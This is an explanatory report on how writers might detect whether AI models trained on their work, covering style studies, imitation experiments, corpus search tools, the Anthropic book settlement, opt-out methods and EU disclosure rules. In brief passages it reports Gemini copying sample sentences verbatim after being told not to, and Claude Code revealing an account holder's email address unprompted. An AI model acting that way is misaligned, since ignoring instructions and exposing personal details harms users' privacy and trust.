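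ChatGPT-3.5 is an old model, but current ones have recognisable habits as well. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and then asked other models which company's model had written each text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The explanations that it and two other models gave for their answers were largely consistent:

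| Company's models | Habits named in the explanations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hedged claims, admitted gaps in the evidence, aphorisms, no comma before the final "and" in a list |
| Anthropic | Fair treatment of opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings, spaces around dashes |
| Google | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers, stock phrases, invented sources and quotations in news articles |

A columnist known for dry wit and quiet endings might well recognise her own style in Claude's writing, but Claude wrote that way in response to prompts that had nothing to do with her.

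These habits may come from post-training, but neither study tested this. One indirect clue comes from the Kimi models made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot, and 77% of texts by the next version, K2.6. Moonshot released K3 three months later, and Fable 5.2 attributed none of its texts to Moonshot. Fable 5.2 and two other models each attributed at least 89% of them to Claude. Desai and colleagues cite an advisory by US agencies reporting that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. If that explains the change, a company can quickly change how its model writes by changing what it adds to the training data. A writer who recognises her own style in K3 may be recognising habits that came from Claude.

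Researchers could test the role of post-training directly with an open model whose developer publishes the weights from before and after it. They would give both versions the opening of the same text to continue. If only the later version sounded like the writer, post-training would be the cause, but the model could have learned either a general habit or the writer's style from her own chats.

Writers may also pick up phrases from models, by reading a lot of machine prose or editing with a chatbot every day. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31.1% of the text, measured in tokens, on web pages from August 2026 that had passed a quality filter. Ilse can check for this by comparing the reply with posts she wrote before she used chatbots. If the reply resembles only her recent posts, she may have learned from the model.

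### Text already in the conversation

A chatbot's reply depends on all the text the software gives the model, including earlier messages in the conversation, saved memories and personal instructions. A model can copy a person's style from this text even if it was never trained on their writing. This is called in-context mirroring.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a writing tool that does this deliberately. It extracts traits such as tone, formality, sentence structure and word choice from a short sample of someone's writing and uses them to shape its suggestions. This raised writers' sense of owning the text by about 0.43 points, and the share of AI text they used rose by about five percentage points. So a writing sample in the conversation is enough to make a model's text feel more like one's own. If Ilse pasted two drafts into the chat before asking about the bass button, she should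 expect some likeness to her own writing.

The software can also pass on details that the user never typed. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when it named them as the author of a text they had written. For this reason, the researchers ran nearly all their authorship tests through the programming interface.

### How well models imitate ordinary writers

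If models could imitate anybody from a few samples, a close likeness in a long conversation would not be surprising. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 ordinary people who had written emails, news articles, forum posts or blogs.

For each test, the researchers took a real text and had a model summarise it. They gave the summary to the model under test, together with five other texts by the same person, and asked it to write the piece in that person's style. A separate program, trained to judge whether two texts have the same author, then compared the imitation with the original. On pairs of human texts, this program was right 88% to 91% of the time. As a control, the researchers gave four of the models only the summary. The table shows how often the program accepted the imitation as the same person's work:

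| Kind of writing | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blog posts | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The first column matters most for recognition. The program accepted more than nine in ten news articles by models that had no sample of the reporter's writing. The imitations seem to have passed because news articles follow strict conventions and each imitation covered the same events as the original. A reporter who asks a chatbot to write up a story she has covered may therefore get something very like her own version, whether or not the model trained on her work.

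For blogs, models given the subject and genre produced a match less than 11% of the time, and five samples raised this only to about a fifth. So a close likeness to a blogger needs more explanation than a close likeness to a news reporter. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

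A stricter test makes the email result seem less impressive. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o imitate individual people's emails, text messages and tweets. For each kind of writing, GPT-4o rewrote one text by somebody else in the style of each target author, so the imitations were on a different subject from the target's own writing. The prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and texts and voted on the best.

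Six established methods of authorship verification mostly rejected the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. Some methods rejected imitations more reliably than real texts by other people. For emails, one method's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because GPT-4o used too many different words. People reuse words and phrases, and the imitations had less of this repetition than the real writers' texts.

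They also recount a murder case that shows how a likeness can mislead. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he did too. Forensic linguists could tell the difference because he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did. Ilse may notice that a reply has her dashes and short sentences but miss that it uses them differently.

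### The best mimic copied its prompt

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers whose style stayed very consistent from one review to the next. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a review of a different kind of product in that person's style.

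To score the results, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author usually lie close together. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as a success if it was less than 0.26 from the person's real reviews:

| Model | Average distance from the real reviews | Successful imitations |
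|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.44 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. In 200 reviews written with the simpler prompt, the researchers counted 743 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the samples. They found only 58 exact matches between one half of the reviewers' own reviews and the other half. Gemini also copied some sentences with light edits. One reviewer had complained that "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". In a second prompt, the researchers instructed the models not to copy, but Gemini still produced 690 exact matches.

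These results suggest a simple check for a writer who has pasted her drafts into a chat. If a striking phrase in the reply also appears in her earlier messages, the model probably took it from there, so the phrase is not evidence either way about whether the model had trained on her writing before the conversation.

Even within this consistent group, the more alike a person's reviews were, the more closely most models imitated their style. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. So if Ilse writes in a very consistent style, she can expect closer imitation than a friend whose posts vary from week to week.

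The models in these experiments were told to imitate someone, unlike a model answering an ordinary question about a bass button. The results show how much of a person's style a model can copy from text it is given when told to, but none of the experiments measured how much it copies without that instruction.

Even training a model on one person's writing may leave its text sounding like a machine's. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes small models, each tuned to one user's writing and used to rewrite AI-edited text in that user's style. Several AI judges rated how machine-like each text sounded, from 0 to 10. The users' own paragraphs averaged 3.5, the AI text 6.9 and the tuned rewrites 5.3. The ratings don't measure whether a rewrite sounded like the user, since a text could sound human without sounding like that person.

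### Imitation from a username alone

In all these experiments, the models had a sample of the person's writing, a summary of it or special training on it. Desai and colleagues tried imitation without any of these. For each of 565 Reddit accounts, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 the username and the name of a topic forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. Then they gave each comment to Opus 5.5 in a separate request, without the username, and asked who had written it.

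They sorted the accounts by how familiar the model had rated each username and by whether it could name the account from its owner's real comments. The table shows how often the model named the target from at least one of the two imitations:

| | Could name the account from real comments | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the username as familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Did not | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 |

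Apart from the forum's name, everything that made these imitations recognisable must have come from training, because the model had no writing sample and no web access. The 149 accounts in the bottom right-hand cell serve as a control, since some of them should have been recognised too if the forum alone had been enough to identify the target. Familiarity with a username wasn't enough either, as the 4% shows. The imitations worked mainly for people whose writing the model could already identify.

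The experiment's weak point is that Opus 5.5 was recognising its own imitations, so it might have relied on a cliché that it associates with the user and that nobody else would notice. Perhaps it has one user mention a favourite programming language in every comment, and then names that user whenever the language comes up. Neither the account holders nor any other people judged the comments. The experiment also didn't separate a user's style from their usual subjects.

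Even so, this kind of likeness is much better evidence of training than Ilse's feeling about the bass button, which came from an answer to a question that didn't mention her. Her posts are such a tiny share of the training text that they seem unlikely to noticeably change how a model answers everybody. A model might learn her style in some detail and still show no sign of it until a prompt mentions her.

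### How well people judge likeness to themselves

Ilse's feeling depends on her ability to judge what sounds like her. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared such judgements with measurements. They gave 81 people writing tasks in which the participants cared about their personal style, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. Participants did some of the tasks entirely by themselves. For others, they supplied a few details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it until it sounded like them.

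Participants rated how well each text captured their style on a five-point scale. The researchers separately measured how similar each text was to what the participant had written without help, using the same kind of program as Gupta and Ishihara.

Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' own writing, and the participants noticed the improvement. But the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's writing than to their authors' unaided writing. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to their own authors' unaided writing. Yet on average, participants rated the edited drafts as just as much like them as the texts they had written alone.

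Ratings and measurements were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.244, so the measured likeness accounted for only about 6% of the variation in a person's ratings. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may look for well-known signs of AI writing, such as dashes or the word "delve", and miss the less obvious ones, or that the program may measure features that people don't consider part of their style. The program also had few unaided texts to compare against, and those came from different tasks, so it may have underestimated the real likeness.

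The participants had supplied details and edited the drafts, which gave them a reason to feel the texts were theirs. Ilse did neither, so her judgement may be less biased. But the study provides no evidence that people can judge likeness precisely enough to detect a single writer's influence on a model.

Writers can also remember a phrase but forget who supplied it. This is a well-known error in source monitoring, the psychologists' term for working out where a remembered idea came from. Ilse may have pasted the comparison of reeds to vocal cords into a chat in March and forgotten, in which case the model could have copied it from the chat. Or she may have read it in an old repair manual and used it for so many years that she came to think of it as hers, in which case the model could have copied it from the manual. None of the studies above measured how often such mistakes happen with chatbots,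 or how reliably people can tell their own prose from similar prose. Dated drafts, chat histories and a web search for the exact phrase are more reliable than memory.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern when Ilse changes the conditions:

| Cause of the likeness | What she would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Shared schooling or genre | It is about as strong with models from several companies, and other people with the same background notice it in their own replies |
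| The model's own habits | It is strong with one company's model and weak with others, and it appears in replies to strangers on any subject |
| Her own text in the conversation or saved memory | It fades in a new conversation with memory and personal instructions off |
| Habits she picked up from models | It is much weaker when she compares the reply with her writing from before she used chatbots |
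| Knowledge of her that the model gained in training | It appears when a new conversation mentions her name, and not when it mentions an invented one |

The patterns won't always be clear, because more than one cause can be at work and companies may have trained their models on similar text. The last row uses an invented name because the model could write a plausible accordion post for anybody. A good test would ask for two posts on the same topic, one by Ilse Brandt and one by Petra Holm, an invented repairer, and would describe both women in the same words. It would also ask the model to leave out names, places and personal history, so that details learned from a newspaper profile of Ilse don't reveal which post is meant to be hers.

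A friend could do this for ten topics through the programming interface and shuffle each pair. Ilse would then choose the post in each pair that sounds more like her, without knowing which prompt produced which post. If she were guessing, she would have about a 1% chance of choosing the Ilse version at least nine times out of ten, and about a 5% chance of at least eight. Since people judge their own style poorly, two readers who know her blog well should make the choices separately.

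If Ilse and her readers passed this test, she would have good evidence that training taught the model something about how she writes. The model could still have learned it from a copy of her blog on another site, as it could if it named her as the author of a new text. She would learn little if they failed, because Opus 5.5's imitations were unrecognisable for more than half of the accounts that it both found familiar and could identify, even though it had learned a good deal about most of those people.

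### An experiment on the feeling itself

None of these studies tested whether writers whose work was in a model's training data recognise themselves in its output more often than writers whose work was not. An experiment could test this with an open model.

Researchers would recruit bloggers and divide them at random into two groups. They would make two copies of a partly trained model, continue training one on the first group's posts and the other on the second group's, and give both the same post-training. Each blogger would then read two replies to the same question, one from each copy, and choose the reply that sounds more like them. Neither the bloggers nor the experimenters would know which copy had trained on whose posts.

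Shared schooling, the model's own habits and anything the blogger had picked up from chatbots would affect both replies about equally, so only the blogger's own posts should influence the choice. If bloggers chose the copy trained on their posts 60% of the time, a study with one choice per person would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from random guessing at the usual 5% significance threshold.

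The researchers should run the test once with ordinary questions and once with prompts that name the blogger, because what a model has learned about a blogger might appear in its output only when the prompt names them. They should also vary how many posts each blogger contributes. A positive result would probably overstate the effect in commercial models, because the posts would be a larger share of the added text and would come near the end of training.

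Before the choices, the researchers should also ask each blogger to read replies from one copy and say whether they feel it was trained on their posts. This would measure how much evidence the feeling provides. Suppose 30% of the bloggers whose posts were in that copy's training data said yes, and so did 25% of the others. The feeling would then multiply the odds that a writer's posts were in the training data by 1.2, raising a 50% probability to about 55%.

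## Catalogues, disclosures and court records

A writer can also check records of what a model's developer collected, without testing the model itself. To prove training this way, she needs evidence that a collection contained her text, that the company copied that collection, and that it trained the model in question on the copy. Public records often cover only some of these steps, so she has to assume the rest.

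Records establish that the open model Pythia was trained on the novel *Sandman Slim*, although it reproduced almost none of it. The novel is in Books3, which is part of the Pile, and Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile.

### Searching open collections

Infini-gram, a free tool from 2024, searches public training collections for an exact phrase and returns a count and the documents that contain it. The collections include Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its early OLMo models. The tool keeps a list of every position in a collection, sorted by the text that follows it, so it can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. About 42 halvings are enough for Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens.

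Ilse Brandt should search for ten or so consecutive words from her post that nobody quotes. If she finds a match, she can read the whole document and often see whether it came from her site or from the hobby site that copied her post, which she couldn't learn from any of the statistical tests. If she finds none, she should try other phrases, because a cleaning step may have deleted a paragraph and a curly apostrophe can prevent an exact match.

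A match proves that the institute trained on her post only if the model's documentation names the version of Dolma that she searched. For ChatGPT or Claude, a match shows that a crawler could reach her page and that the page passed one team's filters. That makes it more likely that other companies used the page, but it doesn't show that they copied it or trained on it.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, starts from a model's reply. When a person chats with an OLMo model, the tool highlights long runs of words in the reply that also occur in the model's training data, and links to the documents containing them. If a link leads to Ilse's post, the post was in the data. But the model may not have written those words because of her post, since the same words may occur in many documents. The tool also misses paraphrases.

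Anyone can enter a web address in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and see when it captured the page. In 2020, OpenAI named a filtered version of this archive as the largest source of training data for GPT-3. To conclude that a current commercial model was trained on a page, a writer would have to assume that the company used captures from the right year and that the page passed its filters.

A writer's own server logs are better evidence of copying, because they record each visitor's network address and the name it gave. Anyone can send a false name, so she should compare the address with those OpenAI publishes for GPTBot. A match shows that OpenAI fetched the page, though it may have discarded the text before training.

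### Looking up a pirated book

Book authors can search catalogues for their work. The Atlantic, for example, has an online search engine for the contents of LibGen, a pirate library. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, used it to look up a book he wrote with six others in 2007.

A match in The Atlantic's data shows that a book was in LibGen by 2025, but not that it was already there when a particular company made its copy. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), The Atlantic compiled its data in March 2025, while Anthropic downloaded its pirated books in 2021 and 2022. LibGen grew in between, so a matching book may have been added after Anthropic's downloads.

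PayAuthors's *Did AI companies copy your work?* (2026), a commercial service, checks a name against the Books3 file list and 25 LibGen catalogues dated from 2015 to 2025. A book that first appears in a 2023 catalogue can't have been in a 2021 download. The company warns customers that a match doesn't show that anyone downloaded or used the work, so a writer who gets one would still need to look for evidence in court records. For Meta, the service cites the 2025 order in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which dates Meta's first use of LibGen to October 2022. The records about Anthropic are more detailed.

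### The books Anthropic collected

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup described what the company had gathered in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025):

| Source | When Anthropic acquired it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Books3 | January or February 2021 | 196,640 books |
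| LibGen | June 2021 | At least 5 million copies |
| Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate site | July 2022 | At least 2 million copies |
| Print books, bought and scanned | From 2024 | Millions of books |

To scan books, Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Its contractors cut the books from their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know* quotes a planning document, first reported by the Washington Post, describing "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world". Anthropic wrote in the same document that it did not want the project known, and the public learned these details through the lawsuit.

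Alsup wrote that Anthropic trained different models on different portions of Books3, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic also used two subsets of the scanned books to train two models. It copied far more books than it used to train any one model, so the fact that it had a copy of a book does not show that a particular model was trained on it.

Alsup ruled in June 2025 without the records that would show which books Anthropic used. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet of the data mixes used to train various models, then took it back in April, and the two sides were still arguing over it at the time of the ruling. Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. He still found that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

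### The list of works

The two sides settled that summer, before a trial. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright owners of the books on a Works List, which anyone can search online.

According to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*, Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers the roughly seven million files it had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and the lawyers built the list by matching those files with book-industry databases and American copyright registrations. Because the list comes from Anthropic's own files, it is much stronger evidence of copying than a match in a pirate catalogue.

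Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the list had 482,460 works, and owners had claimed 440,490 of them (91.3%). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports three appeals in August, two of them by law firms over fees. In November, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of the 23rd, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

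The list shows only that Anthropic downloaded a book, though many authors will read it as proof of training. Coyne, an academic, found six of his books there and wrote that they appeared to be "in the training cache". In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic states that no portion of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

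That statement and Alsup's account can both be true if the models trained on the pirated books were experimental ones that Anthropic never sold. Martínez-Olguín quoted the statement as Anthropic's own representation. A company has good reason to be accurate in an agreement that a court will review, but the case ended before a trial could test the claim.

The statement also doesn't mention Books3 or the scanned books. A novel on the list could have been in a released Claude model's training data through either source, and the list wouldn't show it.

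### Books missing from the list

An author whose book isn't on the list has learned even less. The same court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* explains how seven million files became fewer than half a million works. About three million were duplicates, which left four million different works. About 2.5 million of these were in languages other than English, and most of those 2.5 million had no American copyright registration. Even if every listed work were in English, the list would leave out about two thirds of the 1.5 million English works that Anthropic downloaded.

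To qualify for the Anthropic settlement, a book needed a standard book number and a timely copyright registration, which was often the publisher's job. The Authors Guild says most stories and essays in anthologies don't qualify, because a publisher usually registers the anthology as a whole. SFWA, the science fiction writers' association, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement* that some books in other databases are missing from the settlement list because Anthropic's download failed.

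The lawyers defined the class so that the settlement covers only books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. This excludes *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* by Johnson, one of the men who brought the case, because according to Alsup's order the pirated copy was only in Books3.

The agreement also requires Anthropic to destroy its files from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them as evidence. Anthropic may keep the scans. Once the pirate library files are destroyed, the list will be the main public record of what was in them.

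### A novelist's four books

Andrea Bartz has far better records than most novelists, because her lawyers and their experts examined Anthropic's files. Alsup's order gives the results for the four novels in the case:

| Novel | Pirated copies | Scanned from print |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lost Night* | Three, from Books3, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror | Yes |
| *The Herd* | Five, from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror | Yes |
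| *We Were Never Here* | None counted | Yes |
| *The Spare Room* | None counted | Yes |

Bartz can be sure that Anthropic copied all four. Alsup also wrote that at least one work by each author was present at every stage he described, including training. He didn't identify the work, the copy Anthropic used or the model it trained in that passage.

If Anthropic trained only on the LibGen file of *The Herd*, then by its own account the resulting model never became a commercial product. But if it trained on the scan, the public could be using a model trained on the novel. So even the lead plaintiff can't tell from these records whether a released version of Claude was trained on a particular novel of hers.

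A novelist who wasn't a plaintiff can establish less. She can search the Works List by title and author, which is safer than searching by book number because the list may show a different edition's number. If her novel is there, Anthropic downloaded it. She can't look up whether Anthropic also scanned a print copy, because the list doesn't cover scans. If the novel sold well in print, it is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic scanned it, because the company bought millions of books and wanted every book.

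### Posts, comments and private messages

Other kinds of writing leave fewer records:

| Kind of writing | Evidence that it was in a collection | Evidence that a company copied it | Evidence that a company trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published book | Pirate-library catalogues, Books3 file list | Works List, court orders | Published data, for open models |
| Blog post | Common Crawl, corpus search | The site's own server logs | Published data, for open models |
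| Forum comment | Corpus search | Licences that cover the whole site | Published data, for open models |
| Private message or chat | None | The company's terms and the user's settings | None |

European disclosure rules now require developers to name their main sources, but a writer still needs a record of the individual text to fill in the last column.

For online comments, the platforms' own announcements are often the most useful documents. In February 2024, Reddit disclosed licences for its data worth $203 million in total. Google, one of the buyers, said it could display and train on Reddit's content. OpenAI signed an agreement with Reddit that May, and the announcement was mainly about showing Reddit posts in ChatGPT. Meta has said it trains on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, but not on their private messages with friends and family.

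Such a statement is good evidence that a company could train on the site's text. It doesn't list the comments that the company kept.

### A forum user's comments

A hypothetical home brewer, Wim Aerts, has posted 2,000 comments on Reddit and wants to know which models were trained on them. He begins with Dolma, which includes Reddit comments up to early 2023 but excludes those shorter than about 500 characters. He searches it for a distinctive phrase from each of ten longer comments he posted before then, and two match. He now has a complete record linking those two comments to any OLMo model trained on that version of Dolma.

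For Google's Gemini models, his evidence is the licence. He has to assume that Google collected his comments, kept them after filtering and trained the model he uses on them. That is a lot to assume about one particular comment, but much less about his writing as a whole. If Google kept only one comment in 200, chosen independently, the chance that it dropped all 2,000 of his would be about one in 23,000. Real filters don't choose comments independently, and one that excluded his whole forum would remove them all, so the true chance is higher. He can still reasonably believe that Google trained on something he wrote, though he can't say what.

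For Claude, Wim has Reddit's June 2025 lawsuit, which alleges that Anthropic trained on users' posts without a licence. A complaint states one side's case, so it is weaker evidence than Google's description of its own agreement. Testing the model can add evidence, because Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could often name prolific Reddit users from new comments. If the model names Wim's account when shown several of his unpublished comments, but not when shown other brewers' comments, he has better evidence about Claude than the complaint.

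## What this means for consent, opt-out and disclosure rules

Ilse Brandt uses her robots.txt file to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay away from her blog. Suppose another company ignored a similar instruction, collected all 300 of her posts and trained a model on them. Even if she could download the model and test all her posts together, she might have only about a 3% chance of detecting that it had been trained on them. If the company offered only a chat window, her chance would probably be lower.

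A right to refuse does little to protect writers if breaches are rarely discovered. If one breach in 33 is discovered, a company can expect to profit from ignoring refusals unless the penalty is more than 33 times its gain. Lawmakers can raise the penalty, or they can give writers a way to find out what a company used that doesn't require testing its models. European and Californian lawmakers have mostly tried the second approach.

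### Ways of refusing

A well-behaved crawler starts by requesting the robots.txt file from a site. Ilse's contains these two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first names the crawler and the second tells it not to collect any pages. A crawler that ignores the file or gives a false name can collect them anyway. Ilse also has to know each crawler's name. Some companies, including Mistral, had still not published their crawlers' names in August 2026, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by researchers at Trinity College Dublin. She could block every crawler at once, but that would also block the search engines that bring her readers.

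European copyright law gives such a refusal legal force. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (analysing it by computer) unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. For text on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that writers can't opt out of. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. American copyright law has no equivalent, so a robots.txt file there is closer to a request than a legally binding refusal.

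Other kinds of refusal work differently:

| Way of refusing | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Whoever controls the website | Future visits by crawlers that obey |
| Account setting | Users of a chatbot or platform | Future training on what that account holds |
| Objection under privacy law | People whose personal data the company handles | Data the company can link to that person, if it accepts the objection |

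Wim Aerts, the home brewer with 2,000 Reddit comments, can't use the first of these, because Reddit controls the file for its whole site. Reddit can block crawlers that haven't paid and still sell Google access to his comments.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, varied the robots.txt instructions on their own institution's websites over 40 days and used server logs to measure how well 130 self-identified crawlers complied. The crawlers complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. AI search crawlers fetch pages to answer users' questions, so this doesn't show that crawlers gathering training data comply as poorly. Server logs also can't show what a company did with a page after fetching it.

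### Copies and models an opt-out doesn't reach

Many websites refuse crawlers only after their text has been copied. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a public collection of text from a 2019 crawl. It found that within about a year, new robots.txt restrictions covered roughly 5% of all the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. C4 still contains that text, and anyone can download it.

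Ilse has the same problem with Common Crawl's old captures of her blog. She also can't write a robots.txt file for the hobby site that copied her best-known post, the forums that quote her joke or the newspaper that profiled her. Her refusal might make the hobby site's copy more likely to end up in the training data. A company that collected both pages might delete one as a duplicate, but if it never collects hers, its filter has nothing to match the copy against. To exclude the copy, the company would have to search for her text wherever it appears, instead of skipping her address.

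Opting out also doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Deleting a post from the training files leaves the model's weights as they were, and retraining a large model from scratch for one blogger would cost far too much. Researchers have proposed cheaper methods, known as unlearning, that adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never trained on a text. To check that unlearning worked on an ordinary post, someone would need a reliable way to test whether a model was trained on a single text, and nobody has one.

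### Europe's summary of training content

Since 2 August 2025, companies that release a general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of what they trained it on. For models released before then, they have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a company to name the large public datasets it used, describe its crawlers and when they collected text, and state whether it trained on users' data.

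The requirement that could help Ilse most is that companies list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. (Small companies can list 5%, or 1,000 domains if that is fewer.) A hobbyist's blog could make the list because most domains supply very little text. At most one domain in ten can have more than ten times the average amount. So if the average domain supplied 10,000 tokens, every site that supplied more than 100,000 would be on the list, and Ilse's 300 posts come to about 390,000.

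The list has three gaps that matter to writers like her:

- It covers only text the company collected itself or had others collect for it. If the company took her posts from Common Crawl, it would name Common Crawl.
- Companies list only the main part of each address, so a blog at ilse.wordpress.com would be hidden under wordpress.com, and Wim's comments under reddit.com.
- If only the hobby site's copy was in the data, the list would show the hobby site's name.

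In practice the gaps have hardly mattered, because in August 2026 the lab found that no company had named the websites it crawls. Many companies named Common Crawl, but most didn't say which version. If they had, Ilse could have checked whether that version included her page.

Compliance has improved from almost nothing. In January, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By early December, AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but didn't have it.

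The lab grades each summary by running up to 242 checks. One grade, for transparency, reflects how clear and complete the information is. The other, for usefulness, reflects how easily people can find and understand it. These are some of the results:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative, open data) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
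| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The grades are stricter than the law because Blankvoort and colleagues also give marks for optional details, but that doesn't excuse the worst entries. In a document about Phi-4 that resembles the official form, Microsoft answered a question about training on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

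A high grade also doesn't prove that a summary is true. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that nobody audits the answers. He found that OpenAI and Meta say they trained on user data, while the developers of three open models say they did not. OpenAI's answer is useful to Ilse, who pasted drafts into ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether her drafts were included.

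The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the office also opened a tool for complaints about AI systems under its supervision. But the office will not check whether a company used a particular work, so it can punish a company for leaving out the list of websites and still be unable to tell Ilse whether her writing was used.

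The Commission recommended a voluntary step that is closer to what a writer needs. If a website isn't on a company's list, the company should let the rightsholder ask whether it scraped the site and trained on its content.

Critics blame the rules as well as the companies. During the drafting of a related code of practice on copyright, rightsholders complained that the text "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" (Fortune, 2025). Open Future, which had proposed its own version of the summary, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission accepted broad size ranges instead of exact figures. The Commission's defence is that the AI Act asked for a summary, and that companies have a right to protect trade secrets about how they select their data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares such disclosures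 to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective.

### Asking for one's own data

Of the rules discussed here, the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the only one already in force that can oblige a company to answer a person about their own data. It covers information about an identifiable person, which includes Ilse's signed posts and the newspaper profile of her. She can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on her, object to its use, and in some cases have it erased.

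A company might reply that it can't find Ilse among trillions of tokens. The GDPR relieves a company of some duties when it can't identify the person who is asking, unless that person supplies the missing information. Ilse should therefore send her web address and several exact sentences from her posts. Wim should send his username and prove that he controls the account. The company can still refuse clearly excessive requests and withhold material to protect other people's rights.

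The company may also argue that its finished model contains no personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators should judge this claim case by case (EDPB, 2024). A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of getting such data in reply to a query, is insignificant. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* says that the assessment should include membership inference attacks, and that companies should keep detailed records of how they selected their data.

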